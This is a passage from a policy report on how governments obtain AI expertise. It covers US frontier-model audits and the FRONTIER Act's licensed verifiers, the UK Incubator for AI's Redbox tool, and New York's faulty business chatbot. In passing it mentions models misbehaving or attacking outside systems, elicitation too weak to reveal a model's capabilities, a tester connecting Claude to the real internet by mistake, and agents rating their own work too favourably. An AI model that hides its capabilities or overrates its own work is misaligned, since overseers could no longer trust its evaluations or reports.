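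Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that no date has been set for completing an audit, that there are no clear penalties for missing a deadline, and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" in which the controls should monitor for unintended behaviour. The companies will deal with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

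The accord does not assign any public body to check the auditors, who report to a committee of the client's board. Independent directors may oversee the auditors carefully, since a serious accident could ruin the company, but few boards have members who could recognise a weak evaluation. CAISI has staff who could, but it has no formal role in the arrangement.

The task force might check auditors' work indirectly by comparing their audits with incident reports. It has told companies to report incidents in which models misbehave (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). If a model attacked an outside system two months after an auditor had approved the controls meant to prevent such attacks, officials would have good reason to ask how the auditor had tested those controls. This comparison would expose a poor audit only after something had gone wrong, and only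 if the auditor's report reached the task force.

### Licensing the auditors

The June draft of the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan wrote before the accord, would go much further. It would require large developers to hire a licensed private body, called an "independent verification organisation" (IVO), to check whether they obey the law and whether their safety measures are good enough. The IVO would do this twice a year and whenever CAISI's director asked, and would send the director its reports, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

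In July the two representatives introduced the audit proposals in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill changes who licenses the IVOs and which companies need one. The table draws on the draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) and on summaries of the later bill in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) and on the website PolicyRisk.

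| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing official | Director of CAISI | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Developers that must hire an IVO | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $5 billion |
| Regular audits | Twice a year | Once a year |

The move away from CAISI leaves it unclear who would do the work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill establishes the under secretary's office in a single line of its definitions. This official would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and specify what an assessment must contain and when an IVO loses its licence. The under secretary would also receive reports of critical safety incidents, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026)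 from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A new office could borrow CAISI's experts, but they already have other work.

The June draft was more explicit about staff. CAISI could pay technical experts up to the vice-president's salary, well above the normal federal ceiling though far below company pay, and its director would report to Congress every year on gaps in the centre's expertise. The draft would also authorise $100 million a year for three years and let CAISI charge developers and IVOs fees to recover its costs. The section establishing CAISI would expire three years after becoming law, which might put off anyone looking for a long career there.

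A licensed IVO would also have to judge whether a model's protections are adequate, which the draft defines as enough to ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. This judgement goes beyond engineering, because two competent testers could agree on what a model can do and still disagree about whether its benefits justify the danger. Fathom, a group that promotes IVOs, says in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that CAISI should define acceptable risk, working with the White House science office, security agencies and outside experts. That is better than leaving this to a private verifier, but CAISI would need people who can turn a political decision about risk into a test that an IVO can run.

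A company could also try to use the draft's confidentiality clause to keep a damaging audit report out of a case. When companies give CAISI information under its listed duties, the clause forbids any government to use that information to regulate the activity concerned. One of those duties is reviewing audit reports and referring violations to the attorney general. A court might reconcile the two provisions without difficulty.

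The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further step in September, so for now the accord's auditors do not need a licence.

### Why buying expertise is attractive

Pay is the simplest argument for using contractors. The law limits what CAISI can pay a researcher, but a private testing group can set its own salaries and include them in its price. The government then covers those salaries and the contractor's overheads, but it may get a specialist who would never have applied for a federal job.

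Contracts also give governments a wider choice of people. Outside testers could assign non-citizens, whom CAISI cannot hire, to work that requires no clearance. The EU's CBRN contract went to a consortium with American members, whose staff might not have wanted to move to Brussels. If the Commission later needs different skills, it can issue a new tender instead of retraining its employees.

Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) argues that private organisations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, likes the FRONTIER Act because it would draw on the industry's own specialists and make them compete, while the Commerce Department set the criteria. If several IVOs compete on the quality of their tests, methods could improve faster than in a single public institute.

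The argument about speed is only partly convincing. A testing firm can hire faster than a ministry, but the government has to sign a contract with the firm first. The AI Office issued its tender in 2025, and SecureBio announced its selection in February 2026. A contract already in place would help in an emergency if it covered the right subject. The Commission had anticipated cyber risks before Claude Mythos Preview was announced, but it could not have hired a new team in the six days between the announcement and the first AISI results.

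Outsourcing also reduces the number of rare experts a government must employ permanently. This is probably its greatest advantage, as AISI's early partnerships showed.

### Why the customer still needs experts

Auditors who depend on a company for their income have a reason to be lenient. Under the accord, a company chooses its auditor and can presumably replace one who is too critical. Licensing would help, because an IVO that approved dangerous models could lose its whole business, but only if the licensing office noticed. Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress created a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies, since it no longer trusted the profession to inspect itself.

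In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that it lacks truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. Such records are important for AI because a later auditor can use the original test transcripts to check how many attempts a company made and what tools it gave the model, which the final scores alone do not show.

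Competition may also push standards down. Some IVOs would try to win clients with better tests, but others might offer quicker, cheaper or less disruptive audits. The client gets its licence to operate either way, so it has little reason to pay for the most demanding audit. A government could avoid this by collecting fees from developers and assigning the auditors itself. The June draft would let CAISI collect such fees, but only to cover its own costs.

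Dependence on a few suppliers is a further risk. SecureBio won its EU contract after an earlier one from CAISI. Its experience with one government presumably benefits the other, but a mistake in its approach could mislead both. European dependence on American testers is also a political risk, because the White House could conceivably pressure a contractor, as it did OpenAI and Anthropic over AISI's access. A contractor's staff also gain most of the practical experience from each test. If the contract ends, the government may have the report and the software but nobody who knows why the testers made particular choices.

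The most serious objection is that a government without experts may be unable to judge what it has bought. Some errors, such as mistakes in marking, are fairly easy to catch. If a contractor sends transcripts of 100 test attempts and has marked 10 of them wrongly, an official with the right knowledge who rereads 20 chosen at random has about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one error. A few people can therefore check the marking of a much larger team.

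Poor elicitation is much harder to detect. If the contractor gave a model weak tools or stopped too early, every transcript will accurately show the model failing, but none will show that it could have succeeded. Someone has to notice that the method was weak, or run the test again and get a better result, and either takes the same skill as doing the original test well. An in-house team needs to repeat only a few tasks, but it must be skilled enough to get better results on them than a careless contractor would.

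Outside testers can also cause accidents, as Anthropic's evaluation partner did when it connected Claude to the real internet by mistake. A government that hires outside testers needs a security engineer to inspect the test environment before testing starts.

### Federally funded research centres

The United States has an older type of organisation that avoids some of these problems, the federally funded research and development centre. A university, company or non-profit group runs each centre for a government sponsor under a long-term agreement. Examples include centres run by RAND and MITRE, and most of the Energy Department's national laboratories. Their employees are generally not civil servants, so the federal pay scale does not apply to them.

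The main reasons to use them as testers are trust and continuity. Federal procurement rules require these centres to be objective and free from conflicts of interest, and give them access to sensitive government and company data that an ordinary contractor would not see. They usually cannot compete with private companies for work, so they do not need to win AI developers as clients, and they can keep a team together for longer than a series of short contracts would allow. Some of their AI experts already have security clearances.

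The Energy Department laboratories' nuclear work with Anthropic is the best evidence in their favour. They helped to develop the classifier, and their scientists had both the necessary knowledge and permission to use it. A commercial auditor would have found it almost impossible to provide either. The laboratories' advantage is smaller for cyber tests, because many good specialists work in private companies.

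These centres are weaker in general AI expertise, and they would have to recruit from the same pool as everyone else, even if they can pay more than CAISI. A centre that gets most of its money from one agency may also hesitate to tell that agency its policy is failing. The centres seem best suited to classified subjects and to long projects such as maintaining a set of tests, leaving the rest to commercial or non-profit testers.

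### The smallest useful team

Supporters of outsourcing still want the government to have some experts. Even the Foundation for American Innovation expects the Commerce Department to set minimum technical qualifications for IVOs and intervene if a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines such a risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which leaves much to the judgment of the official in charge. That official would need someone who could judge overnight whether an alarming report was credible, possibly while both the developer and its auditor insisted that the model was safe.

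The table shows the least each side would accept inside government. This is an inference from their proposals and objections, since neither has published such a staffing plan.

| Task | Minimum for supporters of outsourcing | What critics would add |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying the work | Law, procurement and enough technical knowledge to set qualifications | Evaluators who can say which tests to run and how much effort to put into elicitation |
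| Checking it | Broad technical knowledge to review reports and question auditors | Engineers, statisticians and subject specialists who can reread transcripts and repeat some tests |
| Acting on it | Senior experts who can judge an urgent warning | Enough independent evidence to overrule a developer and its auditor |

Neither column includes people who could train a frontier model, although a regulator that has to verify companies' training records would benefit from one or two. Most of the people the critics would add have transferable technical expertise. Hiring them would cost far less than a full testing institute, because they would repeat only a sample of the work and leave the contractors to build the tests.

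A government checking outside work on the EU tender's five named risks might employ two specialists in each, so that one departure would not leave it with no one who understood the subject. With two statisticians and four engineers to run tests, the team would number 16. At IFP's cost per post, its staff would cost about $5.6 million a year, before computing and other overheads. CAISI's 2026 appropriation would pay for such a team and a few managers and lawyers, but only if the centre stopped most of its present work.

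## The UK Incubator for AI: engineers who build tools for public services

The British government set up the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence in November 2023 to build software that can summarise case files, sort the replies to a public consultation or find the right paragraph in a policy document. Most departments want tools like these and will never test a frontier model or check an auditor's report on one. The incubator's engineers start from models that companies have already trained, so they mostly use transferable skills: software and data engineering, product design, security, procurement and measurement.

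### A team that underspent its budget

Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, called the Incubator for AI a "hit squad". It has the same initials, i.AI, as the Incubator for Automation and Innovation, a Cabinet Office software team set up in 2022. The older team's *About us* page describes quick prototypes for the civil service. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending auditor, reported in *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) that the Incubator for AI estimated it would need £101 million over the five years to 2028–29, or about £20 million a year.

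The Incubator spent £5 million of its £12 million budget in 2024–25. Fudzilla's *UK's AI 'hit squad' can't hire enough staff* (2025), which relays a Financial Times investigation, reports that DSIT, the Incubator's parent department, blamed the underspend mainly on delays in recruitment. The Incubator had 46 employees in June 2025, although in February 2024 Dowden had promised 70. DSIT denied that it had trouble hiring and said that finding the best people takes time. Recently advertised posts had attracted nearly 250 applications, so either few applicants were good enough or the department was slow to appoint them.

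The average salary was £67,300, almost double the civil service median but near the bottom of the range AISI offers its technical staff. The Incubator competes mainly with ordinary software employers, and it struggles to match even their pay. *Use of AI in Government* (2025), by the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine public spending, cites a gap of 35 per cent, or £30,000 a year, between public and private pay for technical architects, who plan how computer systems fit together.

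In its recruitment text, the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence asks AI engineers for strong coding and software engineering skills, a founder's mindset and experience with the latest advances in AI. Since January 2025 the team has belonged to the Government Digital Service (GDS), the part of DSIT that builds shared digital services.

### Redbox, from prototype to closure

Redbox, the Incubator's best-known tool, let civil servants upload documents and ask questions about them. According to NHS England's *Redbox Copilot*, staff from several departments worked on the prototype, which used Anthropic's Claude. The software searched the documents for passages relevant to a question and sent them to Claude, which wrote an answer. NHS England's contributors mainly made sure that the references were correct, so that users could check the answers.

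This work did not require anyone to train a model. A data engineer had to extract clean text from many kinds of file, and software engineers had to ensure that searches never returned a document the user had no right to see. Security specialists had to decide how sensitive the uploaded material could be. Designers had to work out how to display an answer while the model was still generating it, because the government's standard web design had no pattern for this.

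*DSIT - Redbox*, an official transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists no external supplier for the tool. Writing the code in-house was a clear advantage in 2024, when the Department for Business and Trade wanted its own copy of Redbox. With the Incubator's code, joint workshops and a seconded employee, the department had it running in a month.

The ultimate aim was to give every civil servant access to the tool, according to the BBC's *AI chatbot for civil servants moves a step closer*. Outside researchers tried it in July 2024 for Global Government Forum's *Digital Leaders Study 2024* and thought most of its answers were good and some were poor. More than 3,100 civil servants had access during 2024–25, and about 2,000 of them were still using it each month by April 2025. Keeping two-thirds of users is respectable for an optional office tool, but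 it doesn't show that anyone's work got faster or better.

The Incubator retired the code in December 2025. On 1 April 2026, Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, wrote to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that DSIT had closed Redbox and three other pilots. The other three were Parlex, which searched parliamentary debates; Caddy, which helped Citizens Advice staff; and Medguard, which supported pharmacists. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) quotes him as writing that "several of these are now superseded by more modern, widely available platforms".

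Murray did not say which ones. Redbox is the most likely, because it did much the same job as a commercial office assistant, whereas Caddy and Medguard served particular professions. By early 2025 the government had also negotiated discounts on Microsoft products for the whole public sector. The published record supports the common account that commercial assistants made Redbox unnecessary, but does not quite confirm it. The US Air Force made a similar choice. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT* reports that the Air Force closed its own chatbot as the Pentagon introduced GenAI.mil, which launched with Google's Gemini.

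### What to build and what to buy

Redbox always combined a bought model with government software, one of the hybrid options that Singapore's public agencies also use. The Incubator built the chat window, document upload and search that connected users to the model. Companies were improving the same features for millions of customers, and a team of 46 with several other products could hardly keep up.

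The trade department kept its version and replaced the blank chat window with tools for particular jobs, as *From Redbox to DBT Assist* describes (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026). One tool checks the arguments and evidence in papers for ministers, another draws information about companies from internal databases, and a third, still in development, will help negotiators find trade precedents. A software company has little reason to build these tools, because they depend on the department's own records and on how its officials work.

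A department that can buy a general chat tool now has little reason to build one. Building is easier to justify when a tool's value comes from the department's own data or procedures, though the engineers should still expect to replace the general parts every year or two. The Incubator's decision to build Redbox still looks reasonable, because the whole team cost £5 million in its first full financial year and the trade department got a foundation for its later tools.

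There is little evidence that these later tools work. Dennen and Chernbumroong advise departments to measure carefully before claiming any gain in efficiency, but support their own case with praise from one policy adviser, who found the paper-checking tool "impressive". The government had planned to publish a strategy in March 2026 on when to build and when to buy, but Murray paused it in the letter that announced the closures.

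### Consult and the difficulty of measuring success

DSIT kept the tools Consult and Extract. Consult sorts and summarises the public's replies to government consultations. A large consultation can attract thousands of replies, which officials otherwise have to read and group by hand. Extract digitises old planning documents.

In a pilot, Consult's work needed no changes in 60 per cent of cases. This figure is almost impossible to interpret alone, so Fudzilla's description of it as "damning with faint praise" is too harsh. Two officials sorting the same replies by hand would also disagree sometimes, and the changes in the other 40 per cent may have been small, but a tired official may also approve a wrong label. A better trial would have one group sort a set of replies by hand and another sort the same set with Consult, compare the time taken, and have a third group judge the results without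 knowing which method produced them. A statistician could design this in a few days, but would need to be asked before the pilot starts.

Other departments have the same difficulty. The prime minister's AI Exemplars programme supported AI projects across government from 2025. The Government Digital Service concludes in *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026) that departments can run pilots well but that expanding them is slow. Teams struggled to show value early, get through procurement and prepare their data, and several departments often did similar work in parallel.

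GDS reports that AI tools in the probation service have summarised more than 150,000 meetings. This figure measures how much the tools are used. To know whether they saved probation officers time, someone would have to measure how long officers spend correcting the summaries. GDS now plans to support fewer, larger projects and to deal with shared obstacles centrally.

### How large the shortage is

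The usual evidence that Britain's public sector lacks AI skills comes from a National Audit Office survey in autumn 2023. Government Transformation's *NAO: Government needs to tackle AI barriers to realise benefits* reports that the survey went to 89 bodies, covering the main departments and most of the larger agencies. The 87 replies represent central government well, but they cover local councils, schools and most of the health service poorly or not at all.

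Seventy per cent of the bodies surveyed said that difficulty recruiting or keeping staff with AI skills was a barrier. Only 37 per cent had deployed any AI, typically for one or two uses each, while 70 per cent were piloting or planning it. The survey left out individual employees' use of public chatbots and AI features that came with existing software, so it understated how much AI civil servants were already using. It recorded what organisations believed was holding them back, and those that had not deployed any AI may not have known what the main barriers would be.

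The Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that about half of the roles advertised in the civil service's 2024 digital and data recruitment campaigns went unfilled. This is a share of advertised roles, so it can be much higher than the share of all digital posts that are vacant. The Central Digital and Data Office reported 3,905 vacancies, or 12 per cent of posts, in *Government digital and data workforce growing at record rate* (2023). For example, a department with 100 digital posts, 12 of them vacant, has a vacancy rate of 12 per cent. If it advertises those 12 posts and fills six, half of its advertised roles go unfilled.

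Contractors cover much of the gap. The National Audit Office estimated that contractors, agency workers and temporary staff made up a third of the civil service's digital and data professionals. DSIT told the committee that government depends too much on outsourcing for its more technical roles.

The government wants one in ten civil servants to work in digital roles by 2030. According to *Government Departments* (Murray, 2026), a parliamentary answer, the share was 5.2 per cent in October 2025, up from 4.9 per cent six months earlier. Including cyber security and some other roles raises the October figure to 5.7 per cent. If this broader share grew by 0.3 percentage points every six months, it would reach 10 per cent near the end of 2032.

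In a letter to the Public Accounts Committee on 14 July, DSIT's top official, Emran Mian, still put the current share at about 5 per cent and gave no newer figure for unfilled roles (Mian, 2026). He wrote that the government had no clear forecasts of its demand for AI skills. He promised a workforce strategy, pay reform, and intensive courses to retrain existing civil servants as data scientists and machine-learning specialists.

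Pay and a lack of candidates explain only part of the shortage. Another part comes from government-wide limits on headcount, which ministers could change without training anyone. *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (Beyond the Vote, 2026) quotes an earlier letter in which Mian admitted that departments "may be unable to recruit permanent digital staff" even when they have the need and the money. When the limits stop them, departments hire contractors instead, often at a higher price. *Growing digital profession will help government shed 7,000 contractors, Little tells MPs* (Trendall, 2025) reports that the head of civil service operations expected the one-in-ten target to let departments replace about 7,000 contractors and save half a billion pounds a year.

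### Old systems and poor data

Poor access to data limits what even good engineers can do. DSIT classes a computer system as "legacy" if, for example, its supplier no longer supports it, nobody can update it or it is too expensive or risky to run. By that definition, 28 per cent of central government's systems were legacy in 2024. In the National Audit Office's survey, 62 per cent of bodies said access to good data was a barrier to using AI.

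An AI assistant that helps housing officers answer tenants' questions has to look up tenants' records. A modern database lets other software request a single record and returns it in a standard format. An old system may not allow this, so engineers have to copy the whole database every night, and by the afternoon the assistant may be giving out yesterday's rent balance. If the repairs team stores addresses differently from the rent team, the assistant may also mix up two tenants. A better model would not prevent either error. Engineers may spend a year connecting the systems and matching the addresses before they write any AI software, and they still need permission from whoever controls each set of data.

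Progress on replacing these systems has been slow. The government chose 72 of the riskiest for repair by 2025, but 21 still had no repair funding when the committee reported. In May 2026 DSIT said it could not rank legacy systems across government because its 2024 data was incomplete and out of date, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). Another letter summarised by Beyond the Vote shows that DSIT also had a method for measuring the cost of legacy systems due in January 2026, but postponed it to the autumn.

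Jonny Williams of the software company Red Hat argues in Raconteur that Britain trains researchers and casual users of AI but neglects platform engineers, who run and secure the systems that AI tools depend on. Red Hat sells software for this work, so he has an interest in the argument, but GDS's account of stalled pilots supports him. When Murray closed Redbox, he called replacing outdated systems "our most urgent task". Experienced engineers would probably be more useful doing that than building another chat tool.

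### New York's chatbot and the skills it lacked

New York City launched a chatbot in autumn 2023 to tell business owners about the city's rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and drew on more than 2,000 official web pages. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that when reporters tested the chatbot in 2024, it said employers could take a share of their workers' tips and landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

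The city added a warning against using the answers as legal advice (THE CITY, 2024) but left the chatbot running for almost two more years, until Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration took it down in early February 2026. The Markup puts the cost of building the foundations at nearly $600,000, while Futurism's *Fight City Hall* gives a cost of more than $600,000. Neither figure includes the running costs.

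The best evidence about what went wrong is the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). It covers MyCity, the $100 million online portal that included the chatbot. The table matches the chatbot's failures with the skills that would most likely have prevented them. These matches are inferences, since the auditors mainly blamed poor project management and contract oversight.

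| Failure | Skill most likely missing |
|---|---|
| The chatbot advised businesses to break the law | Knowledge of city regulations, used to write test questions before launch |
| It refused a question about rubbish disposal, then answered the same question in detail | Software engineering and repeated testing |
| Its answers changed when a user typed "nyc" instead of "NYC" | User research and product design |
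| The city claimed accuracy above 95 per cent | Statistics |
| The city could not show that a consultant paid $2.5 million had delivered its plans | Procurement and contract management |
| The chatbot stayed online long after the errors became public | A product manager with the authority to withdraw it |

The dispute over accuracy shows why basic statistics matter. The technology office left some questions out of its calculation. When the auditors counted every question, the accuracy figure for August 2025 fell to between 84.8 and 92.7 per cent, depending on the week. At roughly 1,100 questions a month, that means 80 to 170 failures a month.

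The auditors and the office also disagreed about user feedback. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 but rated only 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported that 71 per cent of ratings were negative. The office divided the negative ratings by all questions and got about 2 per cent, which assumes that everyone who gave no rating was satisfied. Neither figure is a good estimate, because people with a complaint are more likely to leave a rating. The office could have asked licensing officials to check 200 answers chosen at random. This would have taken a few days and, if a tenth of the answers were wrong, given the error rate to within about four percentage points.

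New York had planned to develop MyCity with its own staff. It had too few, so it hired about 50 outside suppliers under more than 120 agreements. The technology office rejected all seven of the auditors' recommendations but conceded that a larger in-house technical team would help it build knowledge and rely less on consultants. Its latest budget plan would replace 16 consultants with 24 employees. The Incubator, by contrast, built Redbox with its own engineers and no supplier, so it could close the tool without first having to find out what contractors had built.

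### Whether coding agents reduce the need for engineers

A government that cannot fill its engineering posts might hope that AI will do the work instead. British officials have tried coding assistants, which suggest and complete code while a developer works. *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year*, an official announcement of the results, reports that 65 per cent of participants said they finished tasks faster and 58 per cent did not want to go back to working without AI. These results are self-reported, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

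Taken at face value, the saving is useful but modest. A full-time employee works about 225 days a year, so eight developers saving 28 days each would together free up roughly one developer's working year. If all 46 of the Incubator's staff in 2025 had been developers, the assistants would have added the equivalent of about six people, when the team was 24 short of its target.

AI agents can now do far more than those assistants. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or longer, writing the code, running it and correcting the errors themselves. This is a big change for a small public team. An engineer can have an agent build a prototype overnight. They can also ask it to explain a program whose author has retired, which could be especially valuable for legacy systems.

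Yet agents are less dependable on work that is harder to specify. A coding task usually has a clear goal and tests to check whether the program works, so an agent can keep trying until the tests pass. When the goal is vague, an agent may stop at its first attempt or miss the most important point, and no automatic test will catch the mistake.

Much of the Incubator's work is of this vaguer kind, such as deciding whether officials need another chat tool, working out why they stopped using the last one, and recognising that a 60 per cent figure means little without a comparison.

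Agents would also have done little to prevent the failures in New York, where the city could get software written but did not test it properly or manage its suppliers. GDS identified proof of value, procurement and data as obstacles. An agent can help draft a contract or clean a dataset, but it cannot persuade another department to share its records. Models tend to rate their own work favourably, so a department should not let an agent be the only check on code it has written. Agents that handle sensitive records also need tight limits on what they can access, which creates more work for security engineers.

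Most likely, each tool will need fewer engineers, but departments will try to build or repair many more tools. Britain has so many old systems and unfilled roles that it could put several times its present output to good use. Cutting the recruitment target because of coding benchmarks would be a mistake, though the government should probably hire fewer people who mainly write routine code and more who can specify, check and secure what AI agents produce.

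This makes training harder. The government plans to have 2,000 apprentices on its digital training scheme by 2030, but junior staff have traditionally learned by doing the simple programming that agents now do best. If a department gives all such work to agents, in a few years it may have nobody experienced enough to check them. In *Effective government workforce planning is key*, published in July 2026, the National Audit Office tells departments to plan for how AI will change the number of staff and the skills they need. DSIT cannot yet do this with much confidence because it has no clear forecast of demand.

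## US short-term recruitment: Tech Force, fellowships and a proposed reserve

Two American administrations have run drives to recruit technical people into government. The first, President Biden's AI Talent Surge, hired around 250 people between October 2023 and October 2024, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. That total does not separate engineers who built or tested AI systems from advisers who wrote policy, so it shows little about which skills the government gained.

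The Trump administration soon removed over 20,000 technologists from federal jobs, according to Briefly's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*, an aggregator's summary of a news report. That is 80 for each of the 250 people the surge had hired. It is unclear how many of the 250 were removed, but recent recruits were probably at particular risk because federal employees have few rights of appeal in their first year or two.

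In December 2025 the same administration began recruiting again through the US Tech Force, which aims to hire about 1,000 people a year for terms of one to two years. A full first cohort would replace one in twenty of the technologists who had left.

### A thousand engineers for two years

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, runs Tech Force, which seeks mostly early-career people skilled in software engineering, AI, cybersecurity, data analysis or technical project management. In *Making Government Cool Again*, OPM director Scott Kupor (2025) wrote that about 7 per cent of federal employees are under 30, compared with 22 per cent of other workers.

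Fortune (2025) reports pay of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. This is well above the median for American software professionals and generous for someone with a few years' experience. The top of the range is close to the ordinary federal pay ceiling, which makes it hard for CAISI to hire senior researchers.

About 30 companies support the programme, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir. They offer training and mentoring, and will meet recruits at a job fair when their terms end. They also nominate experienced engineering managers, who take unpaid leave to lead the younger recruits.

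Tech Force mainly seeks transferable technical expertise. LawAI notes that the programme's listed projects include building applications, modernising data and putting AI to use in agencies, but not testing frontier models. None of this work requires someone who has run a large training job. In GovCIO Media's *OPM Extends Tech Force Deadline as Program Tests New Federal Hiring Model*, Arun Gupta, who heads one of the programme's non-profit partners, promised recruits "transferable skills".

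The programme has since added tracks for particular employers. NASA Force, which began in March 2026, recruits aerospace engineers. The Pentagon launched War Force on 30 June (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). According to Jamison (2026, *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative*), it is to recruit hundreds of engineers with skills in AI, machine learning, automation and data systems.

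In December 2026 OPM advertised for software engineers who can use AI to defend federal systems. They will look for vulnerabilities across government and build new protections, according to *The Trump administration is recruiting AI engineers to defend federal systems* (Curi, 2026). Candidates need experience of assessing and designing cyber defences, so the jobs still call mostly for general security skills. Tech Force had expanded into cybersecurity earlier in the year, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End* mentions. The need has grown since then because civilian agencies now have three days to deal with their highest-risk flaws and CISA, which helps them, is short of staff.

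### Plenty of candidates, few at their desks

Tech Force has had less trouble finding candidates than getting them into jobs. On 2 June 2026 OPM told agencies they could choose from 1,829 qualified technology candidates, including people from a separate scholarship scheme (Kupor, 2026, *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*). By that month only about 60 Tech Force recruits had started work.

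FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) puts the number of engineers at about 500 by 17 November, so nearly 90 people started each month between June and November. Kupor wants 1,000 by the end of the year, which would take roughly four times that pace. He might still reach the goal by counting people who have accepted jobs but not started them. In May, OPM had hired about 200 people, but only 10 had started.

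Officials have given different reasons for the delays. The Energy Department's chief information officer blamed lengthy onboarding. Pete Waterman, who runs the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, wrote that the legal preference for veterans had made Tech Force hiring difficult. His agency then temporarily placed him on leave.

Another likely cause is that OPM recruits and assesses candidates, but agencies must hire them, arrange their clearances and pay them. Tech Force began without dedicated money from Congress, and at the middle of the pay range, 1,000 recruits would cost $175 million a year in salaries, more than 17 times CAISI's 2026 appropriation. The Presidential Management Fellows, an older scheme for graduates, worked in a similar way. Over the ten years before it closed in 2025, half of the finalists OPM selected never got a federal job.

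In July OPM told agencies to reserve posts for specialists in AI, data science and cybersecurity in their hiring plans for the following year, and to use Tech Force to fill them (Nextgov/FCW's *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (2026)).

### Managers who keep their company shares

Technology companies pay much of their staff's compensation in restricted stock units, which are promises to hand over shares in instalments, or "vest" them, while the person remains an employee. A manager on a two-year leave from one of these companies could lose a large sum if vesting stopped.

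Two federal criminal laws apply. Section 209 forbids anyone but the government to pay federal employees for their government work, and Section 208 forbids employees to take part in government matters in which they have a financial interest. *Pounding the Rock at OPM* (Kupor, 2026) calls the question of deferred pay an "existential challenge" for the programme.

The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026) largely removed the obstacle under section 209. The department reasoned that a payment breaks that law only if it is intentionally and directly linked to the government work. If a company awarded the shares on its usual terms before the employee joined the government, and also lets them vest during other kinds of leave, the shares reward past work. New awards during government service could be illegal, and the department advised companies to make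 any discretionary awards before deciding whom to nominate.

*DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reports that ethics experts and public-sector lawyers were sceptical of the arrangement. A manager whose wealth depends on Microsoft's share price has a reason to favour Microsoft, regardless of why the shares were granted. OPM expects the opinion to matter mainly for the 100 or more company managers, according to a news report reposted by the law firm Tully Rinckey. These managers will lead teams, so they could influence more decisions than ordinary recruits.

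The opinion addresses this risk by assuming that employees will stay out of any matter affecting their own company, and by relying on OPM's assurance that they will work on separate technical projects and hold no policymaking posts. Yet Kupor's launch statement promised that recruits would work "directly with the most senior leaders" of cabinet-level agencies. Someone who advises a department's head on rebuilding a system can shape what the department later buys, even without signing a contract. The legal reasoning about past pay is sound, but the protection depends on ethics officers noticing when a technical choice would help a manager's employer.

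### Three legal routes for temporary experts

Tech Force is designed for planned terms of a year or two. Agencies that need someone for a shorter job, or only when a problem arises, have three main routes. The table draws on the comparison in LawAI's report on surge capacity.

| | Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Expert or consultant | Schedule A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can come | Staff of universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres | Anyone, including company staff | Depends on the category; most are open to company staff |
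| Permitted work | Almost any, except supervising federal staff | Nothing that regular employees do, and no filling of staff shortages | Fairly broad |
| Pay | Agency and home employer agree how to share it | Up to about $163,000 a year, or the expert can waive it | Normal federal scale, with no option to waive it |
| Length | Two years, with one extension of up to two more | Indefinite for people who work only when needed | From 30 days to four years |

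The first route is a loan between organisations. The agency and the home employer must negotiate an agreement, and this takes three to six months on average and sometimes a year. Under the second, the agency appoints an individual, but it must check that the job does not duplicate its own employees' work. The third, Schedule A, is a set of job categories that OPM has exempted from normal competitive hiring. OPM can add a category without asking Congress, and Tech Force uses Schedule A.

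LawAI found that all three routes, though meant to be quick, routinely take three to six months. It puts the government's ordinary competitive hiring at about 100 days, so the special routes may save little time. Lawyers have to review unfamiliar agreements, and overstretched recruiters tend to use the procedures they know.

### An engineer with shares and three months to spare

To see how the rules apply, suppose an American engineer has spent four years running large training jobs at a frontier company that has not yet gone public. Hackers steal the weights of a rival company's model. CAISI wants the engineer for three months to test the stolen model and advise on how the thieves could train it further.

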